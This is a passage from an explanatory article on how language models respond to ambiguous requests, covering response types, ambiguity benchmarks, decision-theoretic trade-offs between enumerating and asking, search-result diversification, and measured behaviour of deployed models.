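# Committing to one interpretation versus answering every plausible reading of an ambiguous request

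## Ambiguous requests and the ways a model can answer them

A request is ambiguous when it has at least two plausible readings (things the user may have meant) that call for different answers. People often make such requests, usually without noticing. A large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer one reading, answer several, or ask which one the user meant. The choice affects how often the response contains what the user wanted and how much the user has to read or type to get it.

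*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "How many basketball national championships does Louisville have?" The University of Louisville has a men's team and a women's team. The men's team holds two titles in the main national college tournament, from 1980 and 1986. The women's team has reached the final twice and lost both times. The answer is therefore two or none, depending on the team, and a model can respond in five ways.

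| Response type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent commitment | Answers one reading without saying that there are others | "Two, in 1980 and 1986." |
| Stated assumption | Answers one reading and says which | "Assuming you mean the men's team: two, in 1980 and 1986." |
| Hedged answer | Gives one blended or qualified answer meant to be acceptable under several readings, without separating them | "Louisville has had some success at national level, though the exact count depends on what you include." |
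| Enumeration | Gives a separate answer for each of several readings | "Men's team: two (1980 and 1986). Women's team: none." |
| Clarifying question | Asks the user which reading was meant | "Do you mean the men's team or the women's team?" |

Many real responses mix these types, often by giving a main answer and then a brief alternative, as in "Two, in 1980 and 1986. That's the men's team; the women's team hasn't won one." This covers the same readings as the enumeration but puts the likelier one first.

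Models usually commit to one reading without saying so. Stating the assumption adds only a few words, but it lets a user who meant the women's team see that the answer is about a different team and ask again. An answer of just "Two" doesn't show which team the model assumed. The hedged answer is hard to fault under either reading, but it doesn't give the user a number.

The Louisville question has a second ambiguity, which is whether a vacated title counts. The men's team won a third title in 2013, but the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which runs the tournament, later vacated it. The NCAA's *Louisville men's basketball must vacate wins and pay fine* (2018) announced that the university had to vacate records from the 2011–12 through 2014–15 academic years because ineligible players had taken part. A fan might still count three titles. An answer that lists men's and women's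 titles separately and gives "two" for the men covers both readings of the first ambiguity, but it assumes one reading of the second without saying so. Most attempts to list every reading are probably incomplete in this way, since few requests come with a finished list of readings.

Enumerations also vary in format. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, give the example of a conversation about Silesia in which the user asks when Bohemia ruled there and then "What other state ruled it?" A paragraph-style answer names Greater Moravia, the Polish state and the Holy Roman Empire in one sentence. A labelled list matches each state to a reading (the state before Bohemia, the state after it, the ruler in the fourteenth century), so the user can find the right one without already knowing the history. A paragraph doesn't work for some requests. In "Show horror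 films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, and each reading needs its own database query. Saparina and Lapata limit their lists to five readings and suggest that a clarifying question may suit requests with more.

A user can learn the possible readings of a request from a clarifying question. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) uses a template made up of the word "which", a category, and then the options. For "Who is Catch Me If You Can based on?", this gives "Which version: the 2002 film, the book, or the musical?" The model must already have found the readings to ask this, so a good question of this kind takes much the same knowledge as an enumeration.

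Terms vary between papers. Berant and colleagues list guessing, enumerating and asking, and sometimes call enumeration "hedging". That word fits the blended answer better, because an enumeration gives a definite answer for each reading it lists.

### Ambiguity, missing detail and ignorance

A request can leave a lot open without being ambiguous. "Suggest a name for my cat" has one meaning, but the user has stated no preferences, so thousands of names would do. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) excludes such open-ended questions when it scores responses, because they have no finite list of correct answers. A request can also leave the form of the answer open. The definition of ambiguity in *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) excludes uncertainty about whether a user would accept extra columns in a table of results.

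The line between an ambiguous question and a question with several correct answers is not sharp. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorted examples from AmbigQA, a collection of search questions, by the cause of the ambiguity. In 48%, a word or name had several referents, as in "Who wins at the end of friday night lights?", where the title belongs to a film, a book and a television series. Another 44% had several valid outputs, as in "When did west germany win the world cup?" West Germany won in 1954, 1974 and 1990, so the question arguably has a single meaning, and a complete answer lists all three years. Results on AmbigQA therefore probably make listing every answer look better than it would on requests where only one of the answers can be of any use to the user.

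Ambiguity is a different problem from ignorance, since a model may know which team the user means and still not know how many titles that team has. Zhang and Choi describe the two problems with terms from statistics. Aleatoric uncertainty often comes from ambiguity in the request, and a reply from the user can remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, so asking what the user meant won't help. A clarifying question is therefore useful only when the intent is unclear and the model could answer correctly once it knew the intent. The two problems are easy to confuse when judging by the response alone, because a vague, qualified answer may be an attempt to satisfy two readings or a way to hide that the model doesn't know.

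A model can also miss an ambiguity because it lacks the relevant knowledge. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* distinguishes questions that are obviously ambiguous, such as "Who won?", from questions that only someone with the relevant knowledge would recognize as ambiguous. The Louisville question is the second kind, because a model with no information about the women's team can't mention the second reading.

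Not every ambiguity needs to be addressed. Zhang and Choi point out that "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but typically does not. They suggest that when one reading is that much more likely than the others, it may be better to answer directly.

### How tuning shapes the response

Which of these responses a model gives depends heavily on how its developer tuned it. Training begins with a network that predicts the next word of a text, and such a network has no settled habit of answering questions at all. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes an early version of the procedure that turns this network into an assistant. In outline:

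1. People write good responses to sample requests, and the developer trains the network to imitate them. If the writers tend to answer the likeliest reading and stop there, the network picks up that habit.
2. The network generates two or more responses to the same request, and human raters say which they prefer.
3. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It takes a request and a response and returns a single number, the score.
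4. In reinforcement learning, the chat model generates responses to further requests, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty usually stops the chat model from drifting too far from where it started.

Developers also use rewards that a program computes, for instance by comparing a response with a list of correct answers. The designer then decides directly whether one right answer earns the full reward.

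Step 3 needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write *r*(*x*, *a*) for the score of response *a* to request *x*. The probability that a rater prefers *a* to another response *b* is then

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}$$

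A response's chance of winning is *e* raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of that quantity for both responses. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

Suppose that 80 of 100 raters take the Louisville question to be about the men's team, 20 take it to be about the women's, and each prefers the response that answers their own reading. "Two" then beats "None" 80% of the time, and the fitted lead is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. That number reflects how common each reading is among the raters, who may differ from the users. Now suppose the raters compare "Two" with a response that answers both readings. The 20 will presumably choose the longer response, since it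 contains their answer. The outcome depends on the other 80, who need only "Two" and for whom the extra sentence is just more to read. If half of them prefer the longer response anyway, it wins 60 to 40 and earns the higher score. If only a quarter of them do, it loses 40 to 60. A modest preference for thoroughness among raters is therefore enough to give the longer response the higher score, and this is one way scorers may come to favour length.

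### Four test sets and what they count as correct

Researchers need a list of the valid readings to measure how well a response covers them. Coverage is the share of valid readings that a response answers, and it is called recall when measured against an answer list. Precision is the share of the answers in the response that are valid. If the list for the Louisville question has two entries, the response "Two, in 1980 and 1986" has a recall of one half and a precision of 1. A response that answers for both basketball teams and adds the football team has a recall of 1 and a precision of two thirds.

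AmbigQA, from 2020, contains 14,042 real search questions. *ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) reports that at least one annotator judged 7,207 of them, just over half, to be ambiguous. Each ambiguous question comes with 2 to 46 rewritten versions, one per reading, and a short answer to each. In the original task, a model must find every plausible answer and supply the rewritten question that goes with it.

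The lists of readings are imperfect. "Who was the mother of dragons married to?", about a *Game of Thrones* character, has four rewritten versions, but their answers include only two husbands. Berant and colleagues found some of the listed readings implausible and used a language model to filter the questions. The human editors behind *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* marked only 1.5% of the ambiguous questions as having a single reading. These findings are compatible, since a question can have two genuine readings and a doubtful third.

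AmbigQA doesn't record how often people mean each reading. Berant and colleagues treat all readings as equally likely, while Zhang and Choi estimate what people meant from the answers that earlier annotators gave to the original question. Both then test a response against one intended reading at a time, which changes what counts as correct. Zhang and Choi accept any output that contains the right answer, so a list of answers that includes it passes just as a single correct answer does, whereas Berant and colleagues subtract a penalty for every word.

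ASQA asks for a single paragraph that covers all the readings of a question and explains how they relate. Stelmakh and colleagues took ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, dropped those with more than six readings, and paid trained annotators to write the paragraphs, which average about 65 words. The set has 6,316 questions. For the main coverage score, Disambig-F1, a separate reading-comprehension model uses the paragraph to try to answer a version of the question rewritten for each reading, and the score is the average word overlap between its answers and the correct ones. This measures recall, and penalises surplus answers only if they confuse the reading model. A second score, ROUGE-L, compares the wording with the human paragraphs and so penalises padding. The overall score, DR, is the geometric mean of the two.

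The paper's own baselines show the difference. One system pasted in a retrieved Wikipedia passage, about 197 words on average, and scored 25.8 on Disambig-F1. Another wrote a 63-word summary from such a passage and scored 21.2. The summary scored slightly higher on DR, 29.2 to 28.1, and on human ratings of overall quality, 41.1 to 37.8. The human comparison covered only 45 questions, and the researchers did the judging themselves, so a gap this small is weak evidence. Still, the judges did not prefer the longer text, despite its better coverage.

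*Abg-CoQA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) contains 8,615 conversational questions about short text passages, of which annotators marked 994 as ambiguous. In one conversation, the user asks about Meryl Streep's next film, then about her character in it, and then "What did she do?", where "she" could be the actress or the character. A system has to detect the ambiguity, ask a clarifying question, and then give the right answer for each possible reply. The researchers score answers by word overlap with human ones. In later work on the same data, Saparina and Lapata skip the clarifying question and score lists of answers for recall and precision. Scores reported on Abg-CoQA can therefore measure quite different behaviour.

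Much of the ambiguity in Abg-CoQA is artificial, because the full conversation would often have resolved it. Guo and colleagues cut each conversation down to its last one or two exchanges and picked out questions that a model answered correctly with the full history but incorrectly without it. Annotators also had trouble agreeing on which questions were ambiguous. On 68 questions that two people labelled, Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

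Ambrosia uses database queries, so a computer can check the answers. Saparina and Lapata call a question ambiguous if it corresponds to at least two queries that return different results from the same database. The set has 1,277 such questions over 846 databases. "What activities does each gym offer?" can mean a separate list for each gym or only the activities that all the gyms share. In other questions, it is unclear which words a phrase modifies, or whether a general term such as "banking institution" refers to a bank, a branch or both. A correct response contains one query for every reading, and the checker runs each query and compares its results with those of the reference queries. Besides recall and precision, Saparina and Lapata report AllFound, the share of ambiguous questions for which a model finds every reading. They generated the databases so that the data would not show which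 reading is right, though real data may sometimes do so.

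## Theory: when covering another reading is worth its cost

Recall and precision leave out what coverage costs the user, who has to read the extra answers or reply to a question. Decision theory handles such trade-offs by putting benefits and costs on one scale and choosing the response with the highest expected total. Berant and colleagues do this with a reward for whole conversations between an assistant and a simulated user:

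$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha \cdot (\text{number of clarifying questions}) - \beta \cdot (\text{words in the final answer})$$

Accuracy, from 0 to 100, measures the word overlap between the final answer the user gets and the correct answer to the reading they had in mind. The other two terms are penalties measured in the same points. If α is 20, a clarifying question has to raise expected accuracy by more than 20 points to be worth asking. If β is 0.7, ten extra words have to raise it by more than 7. The right penalties depend on the setting, since a long list is a nuisance on a small screen or through a speaker, and some people dislike follow-up questions. Berant and colleagues tried 0, 2 and 20 for α and 0.1, 0.7 and 5 for β, and later trained a model to adapt to the penalties given in its prompt. They did not estimate the penalties from real users.

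### What an extra reading has to earn

Suppose a response already answers some readings and the model could add an answer to one more. Let *p* be the probability that the user means the extra reading, *V* the value of a correct answer (100 here) and *m* the number of extra words. A user who means that reading gains *V* from the addition. Everyone else gains nothing, and all users pay for the words. Adding the reading therefore pays when

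$$pV > \beta m$$

Take the Louisville question again, and suppose that 70% of the people who ask it mean the men's team and 30% the women's. One answer takes 5 words, an answer to both takes 20, and α is 20. The model knows both records, and the user's reply to a clarifying question always settles the matter. With β at 0.7, the expected scores are:

- Silent commitment to the men's team: 70 − (5 × 0.7) = 66.5
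- Enumeration: 100 − (20 × 0.7) = 86
- Clarifying question, then one answer: 100 − 20 − (5 × 0.7) = 76.5

The best response changes with the price of words and with the probabilities:

| Men's / women's | β | Silent commitment | Enumeration | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% | 0.7 | 66.5 | **86** | 76.5 |
| 70% / 30% | 5 | 45 | 0 | **55** |
| 95% / 5% | 0.7 | **91.5** | 86 | 76.5 |

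At a penalty of 0.7 points a word, the 15 extra words subtract 10.5 points, so the second reading is worth adding if its probability is above 10.5%. At 5 points a word they subtract 75, and the second reading is never worth adding, because the less likely of two readings can't have a probability above 50%. Asking is better than silently committing whenever more than 20% of users mean the other team, regardless of the penalty per word, since both end in a 5-word answer. Enumerating and asking both always give the user the right answer in this example, so the one with the smaller penalty is better, which is enumerating as long as β, the penalty per word, is below about 1.33.

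Shorter phrasing also raises the score. "Men's team: two (1980 and 1986). Women's team: none" has 9 words. With a penalty of 5 points a word, it scores 55, the same as the question. The 20-word version scored 0.

When a request has more than two readings, a response should cover each one only if the expected benefit outweighs the penalty for the added words. If three readings have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and each addition takes 15 words at a penalty of 0.7 points per word, the best response covers the first two and leaves out the third. That response would score lower on a recall-based metric because it omits a reading.

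A hedged answer scores badly under this reward. The one about Louisville's "some success at national level" earns nothing for accuracy and loses 11.9 points for its 17 words. The reward also undervalues a stated assumption, with less justification. In Berant and colleagues' set-up, the conversation ends as soon as the assistant answers, so the words "Assuming you mean the men's team" lose points for length without improving accuracy. A real user can reply. Suppose the 30% who meant the women's team notice the assumption and ask again, losing the same 20 points for the extra turn and 3.5 for a second short answer. The 11-word first answer loses 7.7 points in every case, and the second turn loses another 23.5 in 30% of cases, so the expected score is about 85. That is almost as good as the enumeration and well above the clarifying question, because users need a second turn only if the model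 guessed wrong.

### When a wrong guess does harm

So far a wrong answer has been worth 0, as if the user had received nothing. Some wrong answers are worse than that. If a wrong answer costs the user *H* points, covering the right reading gains *V* and also avoids *H*, so the rule becomes

$$p(V + H) > \beta m$$

Suppose someone asks for the dose of a medicine without saying who will take it. The patient is an adult in 95% of cases and a child in 5%, and a wrong dose loses 400 points. With the other numbers as before and β at 0.7, silently answering for an adult scores 95 − 20 − 3.5 = 71.5. The enumeration still scores 86 and the clarifying question 76.5. Silent commitment therefore ranks last, although it ranked first in the Louisville case with the same probabilities. A second reading is now worth adding when its probability is above 2.1%, down from 10.5%, and a question beats silent commitment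 when that probability is above 4%, down from 20%.

Stating an assumption also becomes more valuable with the change, since a parent who reads "for an adult" is unlikely to give that dose to a child. The rule is harder to apply when the harm is very large. If *H* is 10,000, any reading with a probability above about 0.1% is worth 15 words, but few models can estimate probabilities that small with any accuracy.

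### The same problem in search engines

Search engines faced this problem long before chat assistants did. In *Ambiguous requests*, Spärck-Jones, Robertson and Sanderson (2007) objected that experiments on search systems assumed every request stood for a single information need, although experience with web search had shown otherwise. *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2008) credits them with calling for test collections that address ambiguity. Santos, Macdonald and Ounis (2015) report in their survey, *Search Result Diversification*, that several later studies put the share of ambiguous queries at about 16%. That figure includes queries like "bond", which could mean a debt security or a fictional spy, but not queries like "james bond", where the subject is clear even though the user might want books, films or games.

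The standard method ranked pages by their probability of being relevant. Chen and Karger (2006), in *Less is More*, showed why this can fail. The likeliest meaning of "Trojan horse" is the malware, so pages about malware tend to fill the top of the list, and a user interested in the Trojan War may find nothing. Ranking by probability gives the highest expected number of relevant pages, but many users need only one, and for them the chance of at least one relevant page matters more. For two results, that chance is

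$$P(\text{first helps}) + P(\text{first fails}) \times P(\text{second helps} \mid \text{first failed})$$

Only the last factor depends on the second page. Chen and Karger therefore pick the first result as usual and then pick each later one as if all the earlier ones had failed. If a page about malware didn't help, the user probably meant something else, and a page about the legend moves up in the ranking.

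They tested this on 249 topics from TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. The share of topics with at least one relevant page in the top ten rose from 79.1% to 83.5%, while the share of relevant pages among the ten fell from 33.3% to 26.9%. Two people had independently judged the pages for 50 of these topics, and the share with something relevant in the top ten rose from 66% to 80% by one person's judgments and from 62% to 82% by the other's. Answering every plausible reading of a request involves the same trade, in which more users get something they wanted but less of what they get is relevant on average.

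Chen and Karger didn't need a list of meanings. Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues (2009), in *Diversifying Search Results*, start from one, together with the probability of each meaning. They write the chance that at least one page in a set *S* satisfies the user, in slightly different notation, as

$$P(S \mid q) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid q)\left(1 - \prod_{d \in S}\bigl(1 - s(d, c)\bigr)\right)$$

Here *P*(*c* | *q*) is the probability that a user who types query *q* means *c*, and *s*(*d*, *c*) is the probability that page *d* satisfies a user who means *c*. If the pages succeed or fail independently, the product is the chance that every page in the set fails a user who means *c*. One minus the product is the chance that at least one page succeeds, and the sum averages that chance over the meanings.

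In their example, a query has two meanings with probabilities of 70% and 30%. The best page for the first meaning satisfies half of the users who want it, and the next best satisfy 20%, 15% and 5%. Three pages for the second meaning each satisfy 33%. The engine fills five slots one at a time with whichever page most increases the chance of satisfying the user. It chooses two pages for the first meaning and three for the second, which gives a 63% chance by the formula. Five pages on the likelier meaning would give only 49%. The less likely meaning gets more slots because further pages on the first add little. Giving each meaning slots in proportion to its probability works poorly for the same reason. For example, a user who wants the Flash player has little use for five more sites after a link to the official one.

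To check the method against people's own intentions, Agrawal and colleagues asked seven paid judges per query to choose what they thought it meant and rate the results for that meaning. The judges chose different meanings for more than 70% of the 200 queries. The diversified top five results scored 0.869 for relevance, compared with 0.860 for a commercial engine's top five, when each meaning was weighted by how many judges chose it. The gain is small given how often the judges disagreed, though they could choose only from the three meanings that a classifier rated most likely.

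If every page answered exactly one meaning and always satisfied the people who wanted it, the formula would reduce to the summed probability of the meanings covered. That sum, on a scale of 100, is the accuracy term in the Louisville example. However, covering extra meanings burdens readers less in search than in conversation. A results page has a fixed number of slots, so a link for a second meaning replaces another link, often a redundant one, whereas each reading added to a written answer means more text for everyone. People can also skip a link after a glance at its title, but they may have to read half a paragraph of an answer before they find that it concerns another team. The success of diversification in search is therefore only weak support for long lists of readings from a chat model.

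A search engine also needs only to find a page about each meaning. A model that answers without searching has to know the answers.

### Readings the model cannot answer

If the model answers the extra reading correctly only with probability *k*, the expected gain from adding that answer falls from *pV* to *pkV*, and a wrong answer may also mislead someone.

Berant and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, on ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. Its average accuracy was 14.3 when made to give a single answer and 15.7 when made to enumerate, a far smaller gain than the 30 points in the Louisville example. The rewards they report imply an average of roughly 7 words for a single answer and 32 for an enumeration, so about 25 extra words added about 1.3 points. Enumerating every time would be worthwhile only if β were below about 0.05, half the lowest value they tried. A model with more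 knowledge would gain more from enumerating.

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) distinguishes world ambiguity, the number of different correct answers a question allows, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers a particular model can give. The paper's example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that knows only the later film can't give both answers, and asking which film the user meant would help it little. Larger models could give more of the valid answers in the paper's tests, but even the strongest fell well short of listing them all.

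It is hard to find out which readings a model can answer, because a model may list an answer it has made up. Tang and colleagues use clarifications, by which they mean rewritten questions that each express one reading. A valid clarification has exactly one answer, and that answer must also be a correct answer to the original question. Clarifications with the same answer count as equivalent. The four versions of the mother-of-dragons question would therefore count as two readings, one for each husband. Under these conditions each correct answer matches exactly one group of clarifications, so a model that knows an answer should be able to go from the answer to a clarification and back again. Their procedure, CircleClar, tests this:

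1. The program asks the model several times to list all plausible answers to the original question, pools the lists and merges answers that mean the same.
2. For each candidate answer, the model rewrites the question so that the candidate becomes the only correct answer. "Scarlett Johansson" might lead to "Who voiced the snake in the 2016 film The Jungle Book?"
3. The model answers the rewritten question several times.
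4. The program keeps the candidate if it is the most frequent answer and its share of the answers reaches a set threshold.

Tang and colleagues used F1, which combines precision and recall, to compare the surviving candidates with the reference answers that each model could reliably give to an unambiguous version of the question. CircleClar had the best score in 7 of 12 combinations of model and data set. On 100 hand-checked questions, mostly from AmbigQA, it scored 74.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, against 59.4 for asking the model once for a list. With the larger GPT-5.5, the two methods were almost level, at 68.9 and 68.5. A rival method called ICE scored 77.9 with GPT-5.5 on the same questions, although the researchers had tuned its cut-off for each model and data set. On database requests from Ambrosia, a single list from GPT-5.5 did slightly better than CircleClar, 52.0 to 48.6.

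The round trip helps mainly by removing wrong candidates, and larger models propose fewer of them, so it probably adds little for the most capable current models. It also can't recover a reading the model never listed, and it won't catch a false answer that the model repeats consistently.

Tang and colleagues choose the model's action by the number of surviving answers. The model abstains if there are none, answers if there is one, and asks a clarifying question if there are two or more. In most of their tests, this rule matched the correct action more often than prompting the model to choose for itself. But they defined the correct action by the same rule, so the result shows only that CircleClar counts answers well. The rule also doesn't account for how likely each reading is. In the Louisville example with probabilities of 95% and 5%, asking a question, as the rule requires, would score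 76.5, while silently committing to the likelier reading would score 91.5.

The rule also doesn't handle cases where the model knows that another reading exists but can't answer it. Under the rule, a model that knows only the men's record would reply "Two" and mislead anyone who meant the women's team. Replying "Two for the men's team; I don't know the women's record" avoids this with a few extra words.

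### Choosing whether and what to ask

Some clarifying questions are more useful than others, and the fixed price α doesn't help a model choose between them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a measure from the decision theory of the 1960s. Let *b* stand for the model's current probabilities for what the user wants, and *U*(*b*) for the expected value of the best action under those probabilities. If the user gives reply *y* to question *q*, the probabilities change to *b<sub>y</sub>*. The value of the question is

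$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid q, b)\, U(b_y) - U(b)$$

A question's value is the expected value of acting after the reply minus the value of acting now. The model subtracts a penalty for asking each question, asks the one with the highest result, and acts once no result is above zero.

In the 70/30 Louisville case, the best immediate answer is worth 70 and the best answer after asking "men's or women's?" is worth 100. The question is worth 30, or 10 after deducting 20 for asking it, which is the gap between 66.5 and 76.5 in the table. If the model instead asks whether the user follows the sport closely, the reply might raise the probability of the men's team to 80% or lower it to 60%. That reply is informative, but the men's record is still the best answer either way, so the question is worth nothing. A rule of asking whenever the model is unsure doesn't distinguish between these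 two questions.

A question is also more valuable when more is at stake. Dong and colleagues combined an animal guessing game, where a correct guess earned a reward of 1, with a medical task, where a correct diagnosis earned 10. A reply that improves the chance of success equally in both is worth ten times as much in the medical task, so asking can be worthwhile there despite a penalty that would outweigh the benefit in the game.

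In practice, they prompt a language model for all the probabilities. It estimates how likely each intent is, predicts the user's replies to each candidate question, and then revises its estimates for every predicted reply. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, they compared this with policies that ask a fixed number of questions, ask until the model's confidence passes a threshold, or never ask:

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
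|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

The alternatives had an advantage because the researchers chose the best settings for them at each penalty for asking after seeing the results, while the value-of-information method needed no tuning. The method still scored higher at the three lower penalties. At the highest penalty, the best policy was never to ask, but the method kept asking until its score was negative. It seems to have overestimated the value of the replies. One likely reason is poor calibration, meaning that the model's stated probabilities didn't match how often it was right. Calibration was reasonable for the animals and worse for the diagnoses, where each correct answer counted for ten times as much.

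### Where the assumptions fail

All these calculations need a probability for each reading, which the model has to estimate. Random error in the estimate does little damage if the probability is far from a threshold, but consistent error can do a lot. Under the equal probabilities that Berant and colleagues assume, a 95/5 question is treated as 50/50, which makes enumeration look better than it is. With β at 0.7, that mistake lowers the score only from 91.5 to 86. The opposite mistake does more damage, because a model that takes a 30% reading for a 5% one will commit silently and score 66.5 instead of 86. A model that is unsure of the probabilities should therefore lean towards covering the second reading when the penalty per word is small. At 5 points a word this no longer holds, since a needless second answer loses 75 points.

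The calculations also assume that readers can pick out their own answer. Berant and colleagues' simulated user knows the intended reading and is instructed to use the matching part of the response. A person may skim, or may not realize that the first figure belongs to another team. If more than 9.5% of readers take the wrong answer from the Louisville enumeration, it scores lower than the clarifying question. In the medicine example, where a mistake does far more harm, the threshold is 1.9%. An enumeration of doses therefore needs very clear labels, and asking about the patient first may be safer.

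In one of Berant and colleagues' tests, asking the simulated user a clarifying question led to higher accuracy than enumerating answers. The test used PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial reports. Accuracy on ambiguous questions was 52.3 with a single answer, 54.6 with an enumeration and 62.7 with a clarifying question followed by a single answer. The assistant, Gemma, had the relevant document, so missing knowledge is a poor explanation for the lower accuracy of enumeration. Gemma may have listed the wrong readings, or the simulated user may have picked badly from the list.

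Finally, some readings can't be answered side by side. Dong and colleagues include tasks in which an agent recommends one flight or buys one product. An agent can't sensibly buy a shirt in every size the customer might have meant, so it has to commit to one or ask. Covering two readings is also hard to justify when the output is long. If someone asks for a 500-word essay on Mercury, adding a second essay on the other Mercury loses 50 points even at the lowest length penalty Berant and colleagues tried, and answering the less likely of two readings can't gain more than that.

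Two independent ambiguities in one request, with two readings each, can also produce four different answers, and three can produce eight, though two or three clarifying questions would settle them. At 15 words per added answer and a penalty of 0.7 points a word, covering four answers loses 31.5 points, less than the 40 for asking two questions. Covering eight loses 73.5, more than the 60 for asking three. This comparison assumes that the third question in a row carries the same penalty as the first, which Dong and colleagues also assume and describe as a simplification. If users lose patience with each further question, the model may do better to ask about the ambiguity that matters most and state its assumptions on the others.

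## Observation: what deployed models do with ambiguous requests

Tested models show little sign of weighing probabilities, drawbacks and harms before they respond to an ambiguous request. They nearly always answer a short factual question immediately and rarely mention an assumption. They ask for clarification or list possible readings far more often when the prompt mentions those options, so a rate measured under one prompt may not hold under another.

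### Factual questions

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA. Annotators had marked 575 of the questions as ambiguous and 425 as unambiguous. Six of the models came from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model responded to every question and, in a separate run, judged whether it was ambiguous. Another model, GPT-5-nano, recorded whether each response contained an answer, a clarifying question, a refusal or some combination of these.

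Seven of the ten models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, and the other three answered 86% to 93%. Clarifying questions were rare. Every OpenAI model asked one less than 1% of the time, and the highest rate was 4.9%, from Claude 3.5 Haiku. That rate isn't evidence that Haiku detected ambiguity, because its rate on unambiguous questions was slightly higher, at 5.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked for clarification more often when the question was ambiguous (2.3%) than when it was unambiguous (0.2%), but 2.3% is only about 13 of 575 questions.

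Su and Cardie also ran the test with Wikipedia passages in the prompt, as in a system that searches before answering. Sonnet's rate on ambiguous questions fell to 0.3% and Haiku's to 2.4%. Su and Cardie think the models mostly treated the passages as a sign that the question was answerable, though passages could in principle help a model recognize that a question has several readings.

When asked outright, many of the models did call the ambiguous questions ambiguous, and the paper's title refers to this contrast. But they said the same of many unambiguous questions:

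| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called unambiguous questions ambiguous | Asked for clarification on ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

The difference between the first two percentages is a better measure of how well a model recognises ambiguity. Across the ten models, it ranges from under 2 points for Qwen2.5-14B to about 24 for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If GPT-4o asked a question whenever it judged a request ambiguous, it would do so for 62% of clear requests. The test may have caused some of these apparent false alarms, since the prompt asked for a list of interpretations and AmbigQA's annotators probably missed some readings. Still, the models recognised ambiguity less well than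 the paper's title suggests. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards direct answers and so teaches models not to express uncertainty, but they didn't test this.

A 95% answer rate doesn't show how often the models silently committed to one interpretation, because GPT-5-nano, which labeled the responses, had no label for a response that gave several answers or stated an assumption. "Two for the men's team, none for the women's" would count as a direct answer, just as "Two" would. Some labels also contradict one another. For GPT-4.1 on ambiguous questions, GPT-5-nano found an answer in 99.5% of responses, a clarifying question in 0.3% and no refusals, so at least 99.2% should contain only an answer. It put only 91.7% in that category. With errors this large, it could easily have missed clarifying questions, or labeled some that weren't there, at the rates the paper reports.

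The models were old when the paper appeared in May 2026. The models listed in the main results are GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 models, though one appendix table lists Claude 4.5 models instead. That table gives accuracy under a setting called "refuse if ambiguous". GPT-4.1 answered 52.0% of the ambiguous questions correctly with the setting and 53.2% without it, so if the setting did what its name suggests, the model must still have answered most of them.

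### Questions with the subject removed

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, checked directly whether models state their assumptions. They removed the main subject from each of 142 factual questions, so a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five models with downloadable weights, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, answered both versions.

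The models asked for the missing information, or in a few cases declined to answer, on 33.7% of the shortened questions. The rate hardly differed between models (31.7% to 35.9%). It is many times higher than in Su and Cardie's experiment, probably because the omission is obvious even without knowledge of the subject. People also seldom ask about "this chief" without an earlier message or a picture that shows which chief they mean, so the rate is a poor guide to how models handle ordinary requests.

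The models attempted the other 471 cases. They got 52.0% of these wrong, compared with 39.1% of the full questions they attempted. Only 27 of the 471 answers (5.7%) named the subject the model had assumed or noted that something was missing. Sadi and colleagues counted these by searching for matching text, which can miss an assumption in unusual wording. The system prompt also told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged them from adding anything, though naming the chief takes only a word or two.

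The tone of the answers gave little warning either. Hedges such as "I think" or "might" appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to shortened questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to full questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Code

A program does one thing, so a model that writes code has to choose one reading of an ambiguous request unless it asks first. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) investigated whether models choose different readings when given the same task repeatedly, as several published methods for detecting ambiguity assume.

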